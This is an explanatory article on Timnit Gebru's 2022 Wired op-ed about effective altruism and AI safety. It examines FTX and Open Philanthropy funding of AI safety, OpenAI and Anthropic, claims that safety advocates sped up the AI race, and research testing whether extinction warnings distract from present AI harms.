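# Timnit Gebru's 2022 Wired op-ed on effective altruism and AI safety

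## What did the op-ed argue, and what was it responding to?

*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) is an opinion article by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in artificial intelligence (AI). The technology magazine Wired published it in late November 2022, a few weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been among the biggest donors to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Gebru thought coverage of the scandal overlooked a larger story about the movement's effect on AI research. Her article was part of a dispute, already several years old, between two groups of researchers who study the harms of AI but disagree about which matter most.

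### Effective altruism and the fall of FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and its followers act on the result. The name dates from 2011. Some of the movement's first organisations compared charities that fight poverty and disease, on the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally, wherever they live. EA considers careers as well as donations. *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2022, a few weeks before the crash, explained that someone with a talent for making money may do more good by "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative job to give the proceeds away. Bankman-Fried was the famous example. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, traces his choice to 2012, when he was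 an undergraduate and the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in the movement, recommended this path to him.

By 2022 many effective altruists had also taken up longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, either of which would cut off all those future lives. When pressed to name such risks, many longtermists put AI at the top of the list for this century, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The same paper notes that much depends on this ranking. If the arguments for it are weak, donors have more reason to fund work on poverty, global health, climate change and the harms AI is already causing.

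The FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant-maker financed by Bankman-Fried, opened in February 2022 and lasted nine months. Its whole team resigned on 10 November, citing possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The staff and advisers who signed the resignation letter, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, apologised to grantees and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

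### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety here means the research community concerned mainly with loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and existential risk. AI ethics is the community concerned mainly with bias, labour, surveillance, concentrated power and other present harms. Both have older roots, but they took shape as fields from the mid-2010s, when organisations began to put AI systems to practical use, as *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers treat getting AI to behave well as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

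The two fields also publish in different places. AI ethics has had two main conferences since 2018, while much safety research appears as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each one engaged with the other side's positions. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure measures separation more than hostility, since a paper on a narrow technical point may have no reason to mention the other field, and only 32 papers counted as "radical confrontation".

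The dispute is partly about labels. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest possible definition of AI safety, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. By that standard, Gebru has worked on AI safety for most of her career. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that the definition fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) add that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it is used on. The quotation marks around "AI safety" in Gebru's headline express much the same complaint.

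### Timnit Gebru

Gebru was born in Addis Ababa to Eritrean parents and came to the United States as a teenager after fleeing the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford, helped design audio circuitry at Apple, and earned a doctorate in computer vision in 2017. She and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini then tested commercial face-analysis software and found that it failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, by roughly 35 percentage points in one product. She also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers. In another project, she and her co-authors proposed that every dataset come with a document, like the specification sheet for an electronic component, stating how its makers collected it and what it is fit for.

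In 2020, while co-leading Google's AI ethics team, Gebru wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper is about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict which words come next. It discusses their energy use and cost, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, the difficulty of knowing what that text contains, and their usefulness for disinformation. Gebru later told The Markup, a news site, that the title refers to a parrot whose coherent sentences impress people even though it is only repeating things. She objected to calling such programs intelligent because the word lets companies shed their responsibility to build safe systems. By "safe" she meant roughly what an engineer responsible for a product would mean.

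Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper ignored too much recent work on reducing bias and energy use. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and wrote that she would discuss a leaving date if Google would not tell her. In December 2020 Google ended her employment immediately, saying it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a letter of protest.

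A year later she founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the effects of AI on marginalised groups, especially in Africa and among African immigrants in the United States. Shortly before the launch, in Wired's *Timnit Gebru Says Artificial Intelligence Needs to Slow Down* (2021), she gave her reason for working outside the big companies: "The incentive structure is not such that you slow down". She wanted research that put the people being harmed first. Her remark about incentives concerned the whole field and did not mention effective altruism, the movement she singled out in 2022.

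### Three causal claims

In the opening of the op-ed, which the Social Science Research Council reposted on 13 December 2022, Gebru writes that over two decades in Silicon Valley she has seen effective altruism gain "alarming levels of influence". She argues that the ideology is "now driving the research agenda" in AI, and that this has resulted in "a race to proliferate harmful systems, ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'" Other writers also read the piece as a statement of the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. Bristow and colleagues cite it, together with two other articles, for the charge that the extinction story distracts regulators, academics and funders from serious current harms and helps the companies responsible for those harms to recruit.

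The agenda claim usually holds that effective altruist money decides what AI researchers work on, but in Gebru's sentence the ideology itself drives the agenda. That difference affects what evidence would support the claim. A funder can buy an agenda by paying for posts and institutes, but ideas also spread by persuasion, in which case removing the funder would change little. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton studied how the safety community formed and found that both money and persuasion played a part. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four channels through which the community's ideas spread: online community-building (careers advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. These channels don't all depend on donors to the same degree, since prizes need one and forum posts cost almost nothing. Members of the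 community then took jobs across industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing say in the global debate, according to the Princeton CITP notice of a talk by Ahmed.

A list of grants would therefore not show whether researchers changed subject because of the money. One way to find out would be to compare people who won grants with people who narrowly missed them. The collapse of the Future Fund is also a rough natural experiment, since a large funder vanished within days for reasons unrelated to AI. Gebru wrote about the field of AI, however, and it would be much easier to show that effective altruists shaped AI safety, a small part of that field.

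The race claim, that people who fear AI are hurrying it along, seems stranger at first. One explanation is that alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, may depend on having more capable systems to study, and those systems may themselves help with the research. Slowing the development of capable systems would then slow alignment too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning, though it opposes a race. Anybody who accepts the reasoning has a safety reason to build the most advanced model available. Another explanation is that safety and general capabilities are often "hard to disentangle", as Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher, concedes in a passage quoted by *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it easier to sell. Bristow and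 colleagues also note that talk of extinction can work as advertising, because it makes the technology sound powerful to investors and recruits.

Showing that these mechanisms could operate is far from showing that they did. The claim needs evidence that particular companies or models would have arrived later, or not at all, without effective altruist money and staff. Commercial competition is the obvious rival explanation, and Gebru's own remark about incentives supports it. Any delay that safety advocates caused elsewhere would also have to be weighed against any speedup. The word "harmful" also needs evidence, though that was not hard to find in November 2022. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientific text, three days after its public demonstration, because users had got it to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass.

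*Mind the Gap!* describes the distraction argument as a worry that talent, funding and attention are finite, so a focus on speculative risks leads to "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with those risks. The people left waiting are those harmed by systems already in use, such as the racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and low algorithmic pay in gig work that *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) lists. Showing that they lost out requires evidence that coverage, funding or lawmaking on present harms fell, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. Increased attention to extinction is not enough, because attention to both subjects could easily rise together when a new product makes the public think about AI. Bristow and colleagues report that the two camps disagree about whether they are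 competing for a fixed pool of resources.

The race claim and the distraction argument could each be true without the other, though many people conflate them. Suppose a donor pays an AI company to do safety research, using money they would otherwise have spent on themselves, and the company's models reach the market a year sooner as a result. The donation has sped up the race, but no fairness researcher has lost a grant. Now suppose a foundation moves its AI budget from wage algorithms to the mathematics of hypothetical machines, and no company ever uses the results. Workers lose the foundation's support, even though the research hasn't sped up the release of any product.

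Longtermists should find the race claim alarming, because a hurried race to powerful AI is close to what they say they fear. But the distraction argument need not trouble them, since they can agree that resources have moved and reply that the shift is justified. Whether it is justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how to weigh future lives against present ones, which counting grants or headlines can't settle.

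### Who decides

Gebru also describes effective altruism as "overwhelmingly white male" and based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. This is a claim about who holds the influence, and none of the three causal claims depends on it, because a representative movement could also speed up a race.

Part of what it adds is an explanation. Critics, as Bristow and colleagues report their reasoning, say that the safety community regards its priorities as impartial but overlooks harms to people unlike its members, because those members come mostly from a few elite institutions and comfortable backgrounds. This is plausible but hard to test. It would help to know whether people from different backgrounds still rank the risks differently after seeing the same evidence. Some of the disagreement surely has other causes, since Bristow and colleagues also find that people from many demographic groups take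 the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously.

The op-ed also raises an objection about legitimacy, to which the group's make-up is directly relevant. Effective altruists say they act for humanity as a whole, including people not yet born, so it is fair to ask who gave them that role and why the people already living with AI systems had so little say. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that scholars have since criticized AI safety's ties to effective altruism for shutting out voices from beyond the in-group. The objection would hold even if every grant had turned out well, but it cannot show that the fear of extinction is mistaken, because an unrepresentative group can still be right about a danger.

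## Did effective altruist money shape AI safety and speed up the AI race?

Effective altruist donors have given grants to researchers and put money into companies that build AI. The grants are relevant to Gebru's claim that the movement drives the research agenda, and the company money to her claim about a race, because companies release products and most grant-holders don't. A New York Times count of FTX's spending on AI combines the two. FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a newsletter summary of the Times report. Anthropic, which develops language models, received $500 million of that, and the other organisations shared the remaining 6% or so.

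### Grants to researchers

The Future Fund said at its launch that it would distribute at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly up to $1 billion, with the safe development of AI among its interests. AI safety projects received far less. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that the fund had granted them about $20 million by June 2022, and estimates a total of about $32 million. It excludes grants made after the start of August because recipients had to return many of them during the bankruptcy.

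Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was a much steadier donor. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money. The *Overview* estimates that it gave $63.6 million to AI safety in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies largely on the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $4 million. When one donor gives nearly five times as much as the next, researchers have a reason to propose work that it will like. But these figures leave out what universities and AI companies spend on safety research, so they overstate any one donor's share of the field's funding.

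Research topics have not always followed the grants, either. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, grew from roughly 70 preprints in 2021 to more than 650 in 2025, while identifiable grants for it came to only about $1 million. AI companies employed many of the people doing this work, and that hiring probably mattered more to interpretability than the donors' grants did.

### How the field recruited

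Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's philanthropy was growing. In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Justin Hendrix (2024) that she had known this community for years as a tight-knit group outside the mainstream, and wanted to see what a sudden supply of money would do to it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the resulting paper, published in First Monday, as an ethnography, in which the team studied the community by observing its activities.

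The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that outthink people. Forum debates persuade the student to choose a career reducing AI risk. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. No donor pays the student, although donors may well have paid for the campus group and the careers advice.

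In 2022 the Future Fund announced a contest that combined two of the study's four channels, forecasts and prizes. The fund estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe through loss of control if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, arrives by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. Because the prize was the same in both directions, it didn't favor either conclusion, but it did draw attention to a particular question, and entrants had to accept that someone can sensibly put a probability on such an event. The fund asked them to post their entry, or a link to it, on one of three forums that the community already used, though it also accepted work published elsewhere.

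This kind of study is good at showing how newcomers enter a field, what they read and where they end up working, but it can't show how many would have worked on the same problems anyway. Ahmed mentioned computer science professors who used Future Fund money to skip a term's teaching and do research, and who thought of it as an ordinary grant. Watching the community from outside would not reveal whether the fund set a professor's agenda, by leading them to change subject to qualify, or gave them more time for research they had already planned.

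Ahmed also recalled asking her co-authors what value the study would have if the community had dissolved by 2023. By 2024, she thought the community was bigger than ever. Its survival suggests that it did not depend on FTX. This is only rough evidence, though, because Open Philanthropy kept giving and ChatGPT, released weeks after FTX failed, drew a huge new audience to AI safety.

Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society who appeared on the same podcast, said that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Ahmed says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists also pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on recent TIME lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field. The fellowships are fairly direct evidence that money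 buys access. The TIME lists are weaker evidence, since people can also become prominent through their research.

Critics and sympathisers largely agree that the community is inward-looking. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, calls it insular and says that "overlapping funding networks" help hold it together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which is friendlier, describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

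There is a good case that effective altruist money helped build AI safety as a field, but a much weaker one that it drove research across AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than fifteen times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2024. If effective altruists influenced the wider field, they probably did so through a few companies.

### Money for OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that this was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that OpenAI mostly worked on advancing the state of the art, but expected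 the grant's main benefit to be a partnership that would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It reasoned that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were already close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from a leading funder of AI safety, and that the money was almost incidental. If so, the grant could have affected the race more than its size suggests, because an endorsement helps a company recruit.

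The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Tallinn led its first funding round. Bankman-Fried and other FTX staff then led a round of $580 million, according to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. FTX invested its $500 million when Anthropic was worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). FTX could expect a return on this investment, but few people outside the movement were offering a young AI company so much money.

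FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024. Two-thirds of it went to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An Abu Dhabi investment company took more than half of those shares, and the trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity also bought some. The rest sold for about $452 million, bringing the total to roughly $1.3 billion, as Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale* reported. The proceeds helped repay FTX's customers and creditors. The bankruptcy ended FTX's grants to researchers, but Anthropic kept the $500 million it had received when it issued the shares.

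### Would the race have happened anyway?

Critics who blame safety advocates for the race argue that people who fear powerful AI found or join a laboratory so that careful builders will develop it first. To stay at the front, in this account, the laboratory has to build bigger models. Competitors hurry to match them, and everyone releases products sooner.

OpenAI's history fits much of this. Dario Amodei, whose teams included many safety researchers, oversaw the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he argued that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as it could but delay releasing them, to allow time to make them safe. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, and researchers at Google and Meta then asked their managers for similar resources. Amodei, Christiano and others had developed a way of training a system on people's judgements about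 which of its outputs are better. They intended it as safety research, and it later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use.

The argument that effective altruist money sped up the AI race is weakest on what would have happened without that money. The money cannot have created OpenAI, which was founded in 2015, two years before the grant. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the effective altruists at "effectively 0%". This person thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm earlier, which would be awkward for both sides of the argument.

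Another participant was less sure, and compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract serious investors. A laboratory with no other money could use $30 million to buy a 26% chance of at least one success. If it could already afford 100 draws, the extra 30 would raise its chance from about 63% to 73%. If it could already afford 1,000, the extra 30 would make almost no difference. OpenAI's founding donors had in theory pledged up to $1 billion, so how much difference $30 million made depends on how much of that pledge OpenAI could have drawn on. Someone who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, rejected the comparison, replying that in their experience investors kept a laboratory going because they liked its story and saw smaller signs of progress.

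Effective altruists may have sped up AI more through their work than through their money. In *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs...*, a 2023 debate on the same forum, a defender of the grant guessed that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. They thought the $30 million had a tiny effect by comparison, and that the grant was not the reason most of those people worked there. These are guesses without a model behind them. Still, so large an estimate is striking from someone who called the grant quite likely Open Philanthropy's best. In an interview quoted in the debate, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force.

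The argument that effective altruist money sped up the AI race is stronger for Anthropic, because FTX supplied most of its second funding round. But Anthropic released its first public chatbot in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT, so it could have intensified the competition that followed ChatGPT but did not start it.

The usual alternative explanation for the race is commercial demand. Once ChatGPT had shown that people wanted such products, Google and Meta had strong reason to compete, whatever their executives thought about extinction. The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic is useful evidence for this explanation, because by 2024 ordinary investors were willing to pay more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, and Anthropic no longer needed donors who worried about the far future. But the sale doesn't show whether those investors would have invested in 2021 or 2022, when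 the company had nothing to sell.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written with Gebru about the beliefs behind AGI, argues that profit is at most half of the explanation. Gebru and Torres group effective altruism and longtermism with five older or related movements, including transhumanism, under the acronym TESCREAL. On Hendrix's podcast, Torres said that DeepMind's founders took the goal of AGI from these movements, and that Google bought the company in 2014 because it saw a chance to make money. On this account, people first set out to build AGI for ideological reasons, and the billions came later because of profit. Torres also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, helped DeepMind find funding, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credits Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI.

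That is plausible as a history of the companies, but it goes too far as an account of the technology. Transformer points out that less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of specialised chips, so a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT. The underlying design, the transformer, came from Google. Before ChatGPT, other organisations lacked the willingness to spend enormous sums on enlarging it. People worried about AGI probably brought that spending forward, perhaps by a few years, but someone else would likely have tried eventually.

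Governments have their own reasons to talk about an AI race. In the UCLA interview, Ahmed traces the idea of an AI contest between the United States and China to Silicon Valley and the US government. She describes an earlier version from the 1980s, before effective altruism existed, when people at Stanford and in the US military presented Japan's AI programme as a bid for world domination, and military research funding followed.

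### Critics who fear extinction

Some of the harshest criticism of safety-minded laboratories comes from people who think Gebru is wrong about extinction. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts what mistakes their community had made, and the answers included supporting the leading AGI companies. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". The experts were chosen informally and can't represent the whole field, but they had little to gain from saying this. A commenter on *What Just Happened?*, a retrospective on alignment research, cites writers who believe that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI made the global situation significantly worse.

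These critics share Gebru's claim about the race but object to the pursuit of AGI for a different reason. She objects partly because it produces harmful systems now, while they think it might succeed before anyone knows how to control the result. A campaigner quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* complains that some in the community still divide AI companies into good and bad ones, although all of them are in "the same race to the bottom". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged staff who care about safety to quit the leading laboratories.

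There is little sign that safety advocates offset any acceleration by slowing AI elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* judged that a much-publicised letter calling for a pause in development had not slowed AI's momentum, and that regulation had barely changed the laboratories' long-term ambitions.

### Who pays in 2026

Effective altruists no longer dominate the funding of AI safety as they did when Gebru wrote. Public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union have committed more than $300 million to it, mostly since 2023, roughly what Open Philanthropy had given in total by the end of 2024. Investors have also put about $268 million into start-ups that sell AI security or interpretability tools. Researchers who dislike longtermism now have other places to apply. But public funders may not set their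 priorities independently, since Ahmed and her colleagues found that policymakers in Europe and America had turned to the safety community for solutions.

The balance could soon shift again. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and each of its seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. They can do so without losing voting control. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026. At that valuation, 80% of a 1% stake would be worth about $3 billion, nearly fifty times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2024.

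The pledges don't commit the founders to funding AI safety, and some of the money may go to global health or other causes. But if a large part reaches safety organisations, the influence that worried Gebru will run in the opposite direction. Donors were financing an AI company in 2022, and that company's founders could now become the main donors to the groups that evaluate it. Even without instructions from the founders, an evaluator hoping for a grant has a reason not to recommend that their company stop.

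## Does concern about extinction take attention from present harms?

Researchers have tested the distraction argument more directly than any other part of Gebru's case. The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023, a few months after her op-ed, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and warnings of extinction became common in the news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published its letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May leading scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

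In June 2023, Nature's much-cited editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that presenting AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the arguments for regulating the industry. It added that this portrayal lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

Price and Connelly replied to Nature's editors within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and Price later published a fuller version in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Huw Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. By that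 standard, the editors needed to be extraordinarily confident before dismissing the warnings as "fearmongering". Price's principle could justify moving some attention from present harms to extinction, but it doesn't show that no attention has moved, and he accepts that time and money are finite.

### Four alleged effects

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from newspaper interviews, blog posts and editorials, including Gebru's remark in 2023 that extinction talk was a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. His co-authors are mostly university philosophers. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

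- Hype and investment in AI increase.
- Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their bills at future systems.

A further premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt all of them.

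They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also point out that academics and politicians signed the extinction statement alongside executives, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates too, usually by playing down risks. They concede that lobbying for self-regulation can draw attention from present harms, but expect profit-making companies to lobby for it whatever anyone says about extinction.

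Their evidence about how companies frame the discussion is weaker. They mention that Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which shows that present harms can embarrass a company into acting. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks. But a company could discourage its staff from talking about specific dangers while its executives speak publicly about distant ones. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, is a better example for their side. He used the distraction argument himself and said that current problems deserved full attention, so a company that wants to avoid regulation can evidently use either position.

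Their evidence about politicians is now partly out of date. They note that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But in 2025 Newsom signed a law on the most advanced models, and New York's governor signed another. *Whose Safety?* cites both laws as signs that political priorities have moved towards catastrophic risk.

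Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one subject always comes at the expense of another. They argue that regulating current systems may make later catastrophes less likely, and that people who worry about extinction have to think about many ways AI can go wrong. Brauner and Chan, two young safety researchers, made a similar case in Time in August 2023. Their article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction. Even so, Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be "some" distraction in practice. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove racist and abusive text from their training data, which someone worried about a machine escaping control might consider a waste of effort.

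That concession matters because their examples mostly show that politicians and companies still deal with present harms. Critics can accept this and reply that both would have done more if nobody had been talking about extinction. The reconstruction also omits the central complaint of Gebru's op-ed, since none of the four effects involves researchers changing subject or funders moving grants.

### Searches, followers and headlines

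Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald for evidence that attention isn't zero-sum. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to people who worry about extinction than to those who work on current harms. He complained that both sides had just asserted their answers. He found only one explanation of how one concern could draw attention from the other, by Blake Richards and three co-authors, who argued that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. Grunewald replied that the attention might come from subjects unrelated to AI, or that concern about one danger of a technology might make people notice its others.

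He found that Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations were about as common after the extinction warnings as before, or more common. He also estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for present harms and the people working on them, after allowing for general interest in AI. When existential risk searches rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized fluctuation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for Gebru rose by 0.2, though the 95% interval just included zero. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and those for copyright by 0.3, and neither interval included zero. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

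Grunewald says that his causal model is not accurate. It assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, but he thinks other shared influences are likely. He calls the result weak evidence. On Twitter, AI ethics advocates seem to have gained followers faster during and after the months of extinction coverage, which at least suggests that the coverage did not stop them from getting attention.

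Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used experiments, which deal with hidden influences much better. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments in February, May and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

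Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The p-values are corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | First experiment to use it | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February, p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
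| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February, p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (May, p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (May, p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. If anything, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, although that effect was weaker in June. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

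The rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, and the distraction argument predicts such a fall. The result was clearly significant before the correction for multiple testing. That correction is reasonable, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses and some tests in such a large set will come out significant by chance. But the corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which does not prove there was no effect.

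The better reason to doubt the fall is that the June experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment had 4,800 participants, compared with 3,000 in May, and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The estimate was slightly positive. The uncorrected p-value implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with May's fall of 0.42. However, half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

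The experiments also tested a mild form of distraction. Participants read a few headlines once, not months of coverage. These ratings let them give every danger the highest score, whereas a voter or minister with limited time has to choose among dangers.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, responded to the study by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He thought neither worry had come true, because safety and ethics advocates had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, even though they were unwilling to work together.

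### Money for work on present harms

If fear of extinction had taken money from AI ethics, grants to its best-known organisations should have shrunk. Grunewald looked at two of their main funders. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a rise from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. The MacArthur Foundation also gave DAIR $1 million in 2021, but Grunewald lists no renewal in 2023. He cautions that foundations take months to decide on grants, and that a change in sentiment may take even longer to reach them.

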